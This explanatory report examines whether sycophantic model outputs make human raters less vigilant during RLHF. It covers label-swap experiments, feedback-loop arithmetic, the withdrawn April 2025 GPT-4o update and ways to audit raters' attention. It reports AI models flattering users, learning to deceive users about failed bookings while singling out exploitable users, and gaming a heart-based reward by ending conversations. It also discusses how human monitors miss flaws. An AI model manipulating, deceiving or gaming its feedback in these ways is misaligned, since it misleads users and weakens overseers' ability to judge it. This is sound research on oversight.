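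Reward models easily learn a bias tied to a recognizable phrase. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of a proportion of the training responses, in one case 40%, so that the phrase became a strong but unreliable clue to the better answer. The ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model was vulnerable to this bias and generally judged normal pairs less accurately than the alternatives tested, especially when the proportion was high. The experiment did not vary labelers' attention, but it does test whether a reward model absorbs a bias of this form.

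### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu, whose participants mostly failed to notice when a page swapped their choices, also measured how swapped labels affect a reward model. Wu exchanged the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in hh-rlhf. Wu then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested them on 8,552 untouched pairs.

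The average reward gap between the better and the worse response fell quickly as more labels were swapped. Wu estimates that the gap halves at about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response scores higher, dropped by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

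The Bradley-Terry formula explains the contrast. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the first response in a pair. If 30% of labels are swapped at random, 62% still favor the first response. An accuracy test shows no change, but the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49. Training multiplies the odds of the better response by e^(β × gap), so the smaller gap raises those odds much less.

Wu checked this with best-of-N selection on 200 prompts, using up to 64 candidates per prompt and judging the selected answers with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. The more labels were wrong, the less the selected answers improved on a random pick, and at 50% wrong they didn't improve at all. Yet every reward model's own scores kept rising as N grew, because the highest of 64 scores is almost always higher than the highest of two. A developer watching only those scores would think the optimization was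 working.

Random errors also made the reward models rely more on superficial features. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. So random errors can still bias a reward model systematically, if it defaults to favoring some feature when the labels are uninformative. Wu measured length and a dozen other surface features, but not agreement with the user. If reward models also defaulted to favoring agreement, even raters who chose at random might make models more sycophantic, contrary to the table above.

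The damage depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, and separately on the 30% with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. The smaller model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn most from close pairs.

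Close pairs are also the ones careless raters are most likely to mislabel, and repairing the data afterwards is difficult. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that finds suspicious labels and reverses them during training. In tests, the method recovered between 27% and 85% of clear-cut errors, with better results for clearer errors. The paper concludes that no method can undo errors on close pairs.

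Two features of Wu's experiment limit its support for the hypothesis. The swaps had nothing to do with agreement, so they show that careless labels weaken a reward model, not that such labels make it sycophantic. The dataset, hh-rlhf, was also noisy before the swaps. Anthropic researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, from which Wu infers that perhaps 10% to 15% of the original labels were unreliable. The halving points therefore count only the added errors, and the total error rate at those points was higher.

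### Closing the loop

So far q has been a fixed number. The hypothesis adds that agreeable outputs raise it. To continue the invented example, let s be the share of outputs that agree when the user is wrong, and suppose that

q = 0.2 + 0.8s

A fifth of raters are then inattentive even if the model always corrects mistakes, and all of them are if it always agrees. Agreement wins a share P = 0.29 + 0.36s of mixed pairs. With β = 2, and each new model trained from the last one,

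new odds of agreement = old odds × [P / (1 − P)]²

With the same raters and training method, the outcome depends on how often the first model agrees. If it agrees 30% of the time, 44% of raters are inattentive, agreement wins 39.8% of mixed pairs, and s falls to about 16%. Raters then see fewer agreeable outputs and become more attentive, and s falls to 5% and then 1% over the next two rounds. If the first model agrees 70% of the time, 76% of raters are inattentive, agreement wins 54.2% of mixed pairs, and s rises to about 77%, then 85% and 92%. The tipping point is at about 58%, where q reaches two-thirds.

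No study has measured any of these numbers, and the tipping point depends heavily on some of them. If inattentive raters chose agreement 55% of the time instead of 65%, the tipping point would move from 58% to 82%. If exposure had half the effect, so that q = 0.2 + 0.4s, at most 60% of raters would be inattentive. Agreement would then lose most mixed pairs however sycophantic the model was, so sycophancy would decline from any starting point. A larger β makes sycophancy change faster but doesn't move the tipping point.

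The example also assumes that raters become less attentive as outputs become more agreeable. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, however, became stricter as models improved. If raters became more attentive as agreement spread, q would fall as s rose, and the loop would tend to restrain sycophancy. The example uses s for both how often the model endorses mistakes and how agreeable its outputs seem in general. In practice, most prompts contain no mistake, and raters' attention would depend largely on the responses to those prompts.

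A constant inattentive share of 76% would make sycophancy rise steadily from one model to the next, from any starting point, so a steady rise wouldn't by itself be evidence for this loop. The signs of falling vigilance are that q changes with what raters have seen, and that similar teams end up with different levels of sycophancy because they began with different models.

The effect also depends on where each round of training begins. If developers restart from the original model every time and replace only the reward model, the changes don't accumulate. In the example, a model that starts at 70% agreement then settles at about 82% instead of approaching 100%, and one that starts at 30% settles at about 9%. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that restarting this way was the most robust of the options it compared, though it left less room for improvement.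 The simulations are mildly reassuring about repeated training in general, because the gap between what the reward model scored highly and what was actually good narrowed over successive rounds, with little further gain after the third. But the fresh labels came from a fixed "gold-standard" reward model, which is equivalent to a rater who never gets tired or too trusting.

Repeated training can go wrong even when the labels are perfect. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study a loop in which the language model produces the responses that the next reward model learns from. The basic version of their theory assumes that every label records a response's true quality. The language model still drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates, those responses fill the next training set, and retraining can reinforce the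 errors. In their small-scale tests, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. They propose adding a penalty to the language model's training that accounts for its influence on the next reward model. If quality declines over several rounds, then, careless raters may not be the cause.

The published model closest to the invented loop is in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Users choose among a model's outputs, the next model trains on their choices, and their tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. The researchers prove that if training uses only these choices, any type of output with a large enough head start takes over completely. If every round also includes enough fixed, real data, the system settles at the same point wherever it began. However, the proof requires so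 much real data that, with the settings of the paper's main experiments, its condition holds only if fewer than about one training example in ten billion comes from users' choices.

In practice, far less was enough. They ran the loop for 20 rounds with an image generator and simulated users. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane images grew from about 10% to more than 95%. An initial preference for cats likewise shifted the images towards cats. When 90% of each training batch was ordinary photographs, all ten kinds of image stayed roughly equally common under either preference.

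The experiment gives weaker support than the theory suggests for a loop that works through changing preferences. The simulated users wanted only aeroplanes, or only cats, from the first round, and their preferences moved just 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. At least four-fifths of the original preference remained after 20 rounds, so users whose preferences never changed would have produced nearly the same takeover.

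## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI had given users' ratings a larger role in training the update. Users' approval fed into the reward and the model became more agreeable, but it is much harder to tell whether those users had also become less vigilant.

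### A new reward signal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

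In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) blamed the ratings more directly in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They reported that OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

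A change in weights can make a model more sycophantic even if every user rates exactly as before. Suppose the primary signal scores an agreeing response 0.4 lower than a correction, and the thumbs signal scores it 1.0 higher. If the thumbs signal has a share w of the total weight, the combined gap in favour of agreement is

1.0w − 0.4(1 − w) = 1.4w − 0.4

This is negative until w passes about 29%. In the ideal case that Shapira and colleagues analysed, with β = 2, a model that agreed with half of its users' mistakes before training would agree with 31% of them afterwards if w were zero, 44% if w were 20% and 58% if w were 40%. These figures are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real weights. But the arithmetic shows that the company could have caused the whole problem by giving more weight to a preference its users had always had.

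### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different people and compares the results. The evaluations generally looked good, and the test users seemed to like the model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

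The A/B test was a weak check on this change. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not whether better ratings were a sensible goal.

A more independent measure can help, as Meta found with its social chatbot. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a reward model trained on user traffic scored the twelfth version higher more than 70% of the time, but user engagement fell in a live test of that version. The developers concluded that they had overfitted to the reward model, and changed their annotation guidelines and data. At OpenAI, by contrast, the live measures were wrong in the same direction as the reward.

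Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers are experienced model designers who talk to each new model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. They write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and that employees set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

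OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh testers' impressions against favourable numbers. It went with the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post on OpenAI's account of the episode (Willison (2025)), considered overruling the testers' impressions the biggest mistake.

That criticism is easier to make in hindsight. If testers often feel uneasy about harmless versions, a company can't stop a release every time they do, and OpenAI hasn't said how often this happens. Still, the testers' attention hadn't failed. In signal detection terms, the people deciding on the release set a high criterion, meaning they required more evidence than the testers could supply.

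### Withdrawal and later changes

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and that volunteers might try some versions early.

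In August, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback", but did not explain how. It was also still working on ways to measure whether ChatGPT is useful over the long term.

OpenAI's figures suggest that later models flatter less. According to *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 report on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, the share of sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, which replaced it in August 2025. In early real-world use, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These figures measure the model's answers, so they can't show whether users now judge answers more carefully.

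OpenAI remained under commercial pressure to win users' approval. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### How a thumbs-up differs from an annotator's label

Paid annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions, follow written guidelines and label whatever comes next in the queue. Users rate answers about their own plans, beliefs and quarrels. They usually see only one answer at a time, they decide when to rate, and nobody tells them what a thumbs-up should mean.

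"Complacency" may therefore not be the right word for an uncritical user. An annotator who skips a check has neglected part of the job, but a user who clicks thumbs-up because an answer was cheering has made no mistake, since nobody asked them to judge its accuracy. A developer who treats that click as a judgment of accuracy does make a mistake.

User feedback also has advantages. Users know what they meant to ask, and they sometimes find out whether the advice worked. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share users' priorities. OpenAI also considers thumbs ratings often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

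Because rating is voluntary, though, the approval rate depends on who chooses to rate. Suppose 300,000 answers delight their readers and another 300,000 annoy theirs. If delighted readers rate one answer in 100 and annoyed readers one in 400, the developer receives 3,000 thumbs-up and 750 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 80%. If half of the annoyed readers then switch to another chatbot, approval rises to 89%, although nobody has become less critical.

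Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out another difference. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and a model can learn to treat them differently. (Annotators who chat with the model themselves, like the crowdworkers of Bai and colleagues, reveal some of this as well.)

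### Experiments with users' approval

About half a year before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues tested what training on user feedback might do. They used language models to simulate users who asked for advice, discussed politics or tried to make a booking. The chatbot began as an ordinary safety-trained model. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained it towards responses the simulated users liked and away from those they disliked.

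When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It endorsed harmful choices and extreme opinions, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Much the same happened in the advice conversations even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful validation. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from the information it had about them and behaved well with everyone else.

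In that case the chatbot scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy. Average approval would not reveal the problem either, because 98% of users would see nothing wrong and the other 2% would be pleased. The release tests that OpenAI promised should catch flattery as widespread as it was in April, but they might miss a model that flatters only a few people.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of booking.

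The experiment is limited because the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users easy to exploit, and we don't know how many real users would reward such behaviour. But because the simulated users followed fixed instructions, they couldn't grow tired or more trusting over time. A model can therefore learn to exploit approval without any decline in the raters' scrutiny.

Han and colleagues later trained on feedback from real users of Meta's AI assistant. They predicted which responses would receive a heart, a reaction that users gave to only about 0.1% of messages, and used the prediction as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They then assigned users at random to a baseline model or to one of two models that gave the heart reward different weights:

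| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful and learned to say goodbye. People often gave a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so farewells predicted hearts. The model with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, yet a developer who counted only hearts would have chosen it.

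Those hearts came from very few people. At the baseline rate, a million messages would receive about 1,000 hearts, and the 28% rise would add 280. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. The live test, like OpenAI's, made the new models look better, but Han and colleagues also measured helpfulness separately, and that score fell. Users were randomly assigned to models, so the models' behaviour explains the extra hearts, and we need not assume that users had become less critical beforehand.

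### Did users become less critical?

The favourable A/B test result is consistent with the hypothesis that agreeable outputs make people less attentive, but it is equally consistent with users reading every word and enjoying the praise, as the experiments on sycophancy and trust would predict. OpenAI's statements don't include a breakdown of the ratings that could distinguish between these explanations.

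The public's reaction, however, suggests that conspicuous agreement can make at least some people more vigilant. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's most vocal users complained right away about unearned flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". That user was deliberately testing the model with a question whose right answer was obvious.

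It is unclear how many people reacted this way. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so even if only one in 10,000 had complained, that would have been 50,000 complaints. The people who complained may have been a different group from those who clicked a thumbs-up. Or they may have been the same people a few days later, if compliments are pleasant at first but become irritating with repetition. OpenAI's remark that it hadn't accounted for how people's interactions change over time fits the second explanation. If that explanation is right, repeated flattery made users stricter.

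OpenAI replaced the April update with a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe as sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included the March one. Yet OpenAI kept that version because of its gains in maths, science and coding, while it had withdrawn the April version within days. Users may have reacted more to a sudden increase in flattery than to its level. If so, a model that became more agreeable in small steps might never provoke an outcry, though a single episode is weak evidence for that.

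Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of whom came to believe extraordinary things it had told them. These are troubling examples of people who stopped questioning a chatbot, but journalists found them because they were extreme. They don't show how typical users' judgement changed or how any of the people involved rated ChatGPT's answers.

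No published data show whether individual users became less critical before the rollback. The question matters because some of the ratings used to train the April update may have come from people who had already used the sycophantic March version for weeks. OpenAI hasn't said when it collected those ratings. Even a rise in the same users' approval over those weeks would be hard to interpret, because the answers they were rating had also changed.

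## Ways to measure and protect raters' attention

A company that runs its own labelling project has more control than OpenAI had over its users' ratings. It chooses what raters see and can secretly add outputs with known faults to the queue.

### From stressed raters to flattered ones

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer the most detailed plan for auditing raters' states, which focuses on stress. They suggest that raters under prolonged psychological strain may come to prefer replies that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate the user unconditionally and delay practical advice. A model trained on these raters' labels would then respond this way to people in distress but answer neutral questions much as before. If the raters simply liked warmth, the model would become warmer on every subject.

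Only one of their five predictions is about raters. They predict that raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing content, and testing this requires companies' private records. The other four are about models, and outsiders can look for the general pattern by sampling replies to 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral questions. But as the researchers acknowledge, finding the pattern wouldn't show that strained raters caused it, because a company might have made its model comforting on purpose.

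Three of the predictions can be adapted to agreeable outputs:

| Prediction about stress | Version for agreeable outputs |
|---|---|
| Preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing content | Leniency towards agreeable errors grows with the share of agreeable outputs a rater has recently seen |
| The effect is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions | The effect is strongest for errors that take a search to find and weakest for obvious ones |
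| Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on distressing prompts | Reward models whose raters saw different outputs differ most on mixed pairs |

To test the first row, a developer would need to log who made each label, when the session began, what breaks the rater took, and which model and guidelines were in use. They would also need to log an agreeableness score for every output the rater had already seen. They could then calculate, for example, the share of agreeable outputs among the rater's last 500 items and check whether labels vary with that share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would consider their hypothesis weaker if labels stayed stable after controlling for topic, model version and guidelines.

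The usual quality checks could easily miss such a shift. Developers often test a reward model on labels they held back from training, but if the same raters made those labels, the test contains the same bias.

Majority voting doesn't remove a bias toward agreeing responses that raters share. Suppose that each rater used to have a 45% chance of choosing the agreeing response in certain difficult mixed pairs, and that months of agreeable outputs raise this to 55%. If 25 raters judge each pair independently, the majority's chance of choosing the agreeing response rises from 31% to 69%, so voting magnifies the shift. If raters tend to make the same mistakes on the same pairs, extra raters add less information, which makes the average shift harder to measure but no smaller.

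### An experiment with known flaws

Even complete logs may not isolate the effect of exposure to agreeable outputs. Models tend to change over a project while raters gain experience, so a rater's exposure, skill and workload may all rise together. Randomly assigning raters to different levels of exposure would separate its effect from those of skill and workload.

The developer would first measure how many seeded flaws each rater catches and how many sound items they wrongly flag. Then a randomly chosen half of the raters would work on agreeable outputs for a month or more, while the other half worked on a mixture of agreeable and blunt ones. Both groups would do the same amount of work for the same pay. Finally, everyone would judge a second set of seeded flaws and sound items. Half of each group should get the two sets in the opposite order, so that a harder set isn't mistaken for a decline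 in vigilance.

The ordinary outputs in both streams should contain errors equally often, and the errors should be equally hard to find. Otherwise the experiment would partly measure the effect of making errors rarer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that rarity lowers both hits and false alarms in baggage searches. A developer who also wants to measure this effect could add a third group that sees neutral outputs with fewer errors.

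The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Stream | Period | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Before | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Agreeable | After | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Mixed | Before | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Mixed | After | 75% | 9% | 2.02 | 0.33 |

Most of the agreeable group's decline in hits comes from leniency. If its sensitivity had stayed at 2.12 while its criterion (c) rose to 0.70, its hit rate would still have fallen to 64%, so lost sensitivity accounts for only the remaining four points of the decline. The mixed group also declined slightly, perhaps because the work is tiring. After subtracting that group's decline, the developer can attribute a 15-point drop in hits and a rise of about 0.36 in c to the agreeable stream.

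How many flaws does this take? Suppose one rater judges 50 seeded flaws in each period and catches 40 of them before and 30 after. The standard error of the difference is

√[0.7 × 0.3 × (1/50 + 1/50)] ≈ 0.092

where 0.7 is the overall share caught. The fall of 0.20 is therefore about 2.2 standard errors (z ≈ 2.2), and chance would produce a change that large about 3% of the time. This is reasonable evidence about a rater whom the developer picked out in advance. But a developer who tests 100 raters should expect about three changes of that size even if nobody's vigilance has changed.

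The fall in sensitivity is much harder to detect. With 50 sound items in each period as well, the standard error of the change in d' is about 0.47, twice the size of the fall. Even if the mixed group's sensitivity didn't change, the study would need roughly 70 raters per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if raters vary in how they respond. A small study could therefore show that raters had become more lenient, but not whether they had also become worse at telling good from bad.

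Whether the leniency is a mistake depends on how common flaws are in ordinary work and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If 5% of ordinary outputs are flawed and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion (c) for a rater with a d' of 1.90 is about 0.34, so a rater with a c of 0.70 is too lenient. If the two errors are equally bad, the best criterion is about 1.55, and the same rater is still too strict.

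### Which flaws to seed

Presenting the flaws in one sitting would probably make raters seem more vigilant than they usually are, because people look harder when flaws are common. The radiologists in the mammography study missed far fewer cancers when half of the cases had cancer. Spreading 50 flawed and 50 sound test items among 2,000 ordinary outputs, of which 5% are flawed, raises the share of flawed items only to about 7%. At 100 items a day, though, each test takes a month.

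The choice of seeded errors also matters. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a test measures how well people detect only the types of error that were seeded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that AI errors may not resemble human ones, and that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to human judges. A wrong date typed in by hand may be much easier to spot than a mistake that survived such training. The best test items are probably the model's own past errors, confirmed by experts with plenty of time. Whoever runs the test must also keep the seeded items out of the training data.

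Other fields already use seeded tests. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), writing for Apollo Research in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, note that American clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the examiners know but the laboratory doesn't. They propose a similar measure for companies that use AI agents in their own research: the share of seeded flaws that gets past both automated monitors and human reviewers. They say that nobody has run, or at least published, such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

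A combined miss rate for monitors and people could hide a large decline in how many flaws the people catch. If the monitors catch 90% of flaws and people catch half of the rest, 5% get through. If people then start catching only a tenth of the rest, the figure rises only to 9%. It would be better to report the two stages separately. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the real detection rate is probably lower than the measured one.

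### Hidden repeats and the severity of raters

Many qualities that raters judge, such as tone or helpfulness, have no agreed right answer, so developers can't test attention to them by planting a clear flaw. They can still use hidden repeats to check whether a rater's standards have changed, by showing the same pair again some weeks later with the two responses swapped and comparing the labels.

Only the labels that change are informative. Suppose a rater judges 200 mixed pairs twice and changes 40 labels. If the rater is merely inconsistent, about 20 should move towards the agreeing response and 20 away from it. If 28 move towards it and 12 away, then

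z = (28 − 12) / √40 ≈ 2.5

which is fairly strong evidence of a shift towards agreement. It doesn't show which label was better, and a rater who remembers the pair may simply repeat the old answer.

Repeats use up labels, and a developer may want to track hundreds of raters who mostly judge different items. Examiners who mark essays have a similar problem, because a candidate's mark depends partly on who read the essay. They often use the many-facet Rasch model, which Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply to labels for hate speech. For ratings of AI responses it would be

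ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives a response the score k instead of the next score down. θ is the response's quality, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, α is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching score k.

If raters can only approve or reject, and δ and τ are zero, a response of quality 1 has a 62% chance of approval from a rater with a severity of 0.5. If severity falls to −0.5, that chance rises to 82%. It would also rise to 82% if severity stayed at 0.5 and quality rose to 2. Telling a drop in severity from a rise in quality requires items that several raters have judged, or that one rater has judged at different times.

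Common versions of the model treat a rater's severity as fixed, which is unsuitable here because severity can drift and needs monitoring, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes. Extended versions allow it to shift, according to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), but many still assume that all raters are equally consistent. A rater who starts guessing breaks that assumption, so severity alone would be a poor measure of lost sensitivity.

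If every rater becomes more lenient at the same pace, having several raters label the same items doesn't help, because they still agree about which responses are better. The model would then overestimate the quality of the new outputs. To prevent this, the developer needs to show raters anchor items, whose quality is set in advance, throughout the project. Seeded flaws and hidden repeats can both serve as anchors.

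Preference pairs need a further change. A rater who has become generally more lenient thinks better of both responses, so severity cancels out when the rater compares them. A developer would have to add a term for each rater's lean towards agreement:

ln(odds of choosing the agreeing response) = quality gap + lean

Suppose the correction is better by 1.39, so a rater with no lean chooses the agreeing response 20% of the time. A lean of 0.5 raises that to 29%. Estimating the lean each month would directly test the third link of the hypothesis, as long as some of the same pairs appear every month.

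### Why time and agreement can mislead

Companies often watch simpler numbers, such as how long raters take and how often they agree. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. That could be a useful warning, but raters also get faster with experience. Longer times can mislead too. Among the GitHub reviewers whom Yu and colleagues studied, the delay before a review more than tripled while the number of comments fell. The programmers who judged code for Wen and colleagues spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs but missed more of the errors. Raters who are paid by the hour and know that the software records time can also leave the page open. Mitchell and colleagues warn about gaming, and about employers using such data to judge workers' performance.

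Agreement has a more basic flaw as a measure, because raters can agree without being right. Suppose two raters each independently choose the agreeing response in 20% of mixed pairs, and all the pairs are alike. They will give the same label 68% of the time, and that rate will be unchanged if both come to choose the agreeing response 80% of the time. Agreement also hid a problem when Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate social media comments. The models agreed closely on whether a comment called for violence, with a score of 0.758 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the five-point answer scale wasn't working, because the thresholds between its answers were out of order.

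Asking raters how sure they are may not help much when they are tired. In an experiment by Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, 36 military personnel searched sonar images during more than 24 hours without sleep. With software that highlighted possible targets, their detection held steady, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. (They never searched without the software while tired, so the study can't show that it prevented a decline.)

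### Seeded flaws as a remedy

Seeding can also make people more vigilant. Airport screening systems do this by projecting pictures of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and telling screeners immediately when they have spotted one. This makes threats more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get and measures their performance, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

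Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students who looked for a letter T among slightly misshapen Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T, and the students got no feedback on them. In some blocks, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and circled it after each response. In those blocks, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later version with two possible targets and eye tracking, the hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

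When students looked for both T and O but the extra displays contained only one of these letters, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggests this was because they looked first at items resembling the letter that appeared most often in the extra displays, though they didn't look at more items than before. Seeding invented references may therefore help raters detect invented references but not faulty reasoning. This is also a reason to distrust a rising score on seeded flaws, because raters may be learning what the seeds look like.

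The extra displays substantially raised the share containing a T, from 10% to 25%. In a queue of 1,000 outputs of which 50 are flawed, reaching 25% would take about 267 seeded flaws, or roughly one label in five. Adding fewer targets may also help. When there were two possible targets, there was still a small, statistically borderline gain for a letter that appeared in only 10 of the 50 extra displays.

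This remedy has the best support of those considered here, but the evidence comes from students searching for letters. Both that task and the airport system also have unmistakable targets, whereas a slightly too flattering response has no distinct flaw that a rater could mark.

Deliberately planted flaws can bias an experiment on whether exposure to agreeable outputs makes raters less attentive. If the flaws make raters more alert, a test that uses many of them will underestimate how much attention raters have lost. The developer should give raters no feedback on the test items and use the same number of items in the exposed and comparison groups.

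### Breaks, rotation and audits of long streaks

Mitchell and colleagues propose many other ways to protect people who oversee AI agents, including training, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. They drew these proposals from other research and did not run trials of them.

Breaks have the longest history as a way to protect attention. Mackworth found in the 1940s that they restored performance. They should help with a decline that develops within a session, but it's less clear that they would help a rater who has learned over several months that outputs are nearly always fine, because a break won't change that belief.

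Rotation targets the belief more directly. A rater who spends every third week on a rough early model, or writes answers without AI help, gets regular reminders of what errors look like. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotation for code review, but their study didn't test it. A drawback is that raters who rotate get less practice at any one kind of task, and practice can make them better, as it apparently did for Rashkin and colleagues' summary checkers. A company could test rotation cheaply by randomly choosing who rotates first and comparing how many seeded flaws the two groups catch.

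Yu and colleagues also propose flagging long runs of approvals for a second look. Long runs are a weak sign of inattention when most of the work is good. A reviewer who correctly approves 95% of items will produce about 18 runs of 20 or more approvals in every 1,000 items, whereas one who approves 80% will produce about two. Attentive reviewers would therefore be flagged more often as the model improves. A reviewer can also end a run with a trivial objection. The second look is more valuable than the flag because it checks whether the approvals were right. Picking approvals at random for this check, rather than only from long runs, gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate.

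### Separating the rater from the prompt

If someone other than the prompt's writer labeled the responses, people would not be judging replies to their own opinions. A related reason to separate the roles, given by Mitchell and colleagues, is that someone who benefits when an output is approved has an incentive not to look for faults. Shapira and colleagues have so far only conjectured that this separation would reduce sycophancy.

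Even if separation works, it addresses raters' preferences more than their attention. Independent raters can also get used to a stream of fault-free answers. Penalizing agreement in the reward doesn't change raters' attention either, because the penalty applies after they have submitted their labels.

### Critiques written by models

Another option is to have a language model point out possible errors before a person decides. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and tested whether frontier models and two commercial review tools could find them. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

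Litvak didn't count false positives, which largely determine whether critiques would help a rater. Suppose 5% of outputs are flawed, and a critic flags 71% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. In 1,000 outputs, it raises about 36 correct flags and 190 false ones. A rater who checks the flags will find nothing wrong about five times out of six, and may soon stop checking. If the critic is very accurate, the rater is in the same position as Parasuraman's volunteers, who supervised an automated routine that caught most faults, and may become less vigilant and miss the rest.

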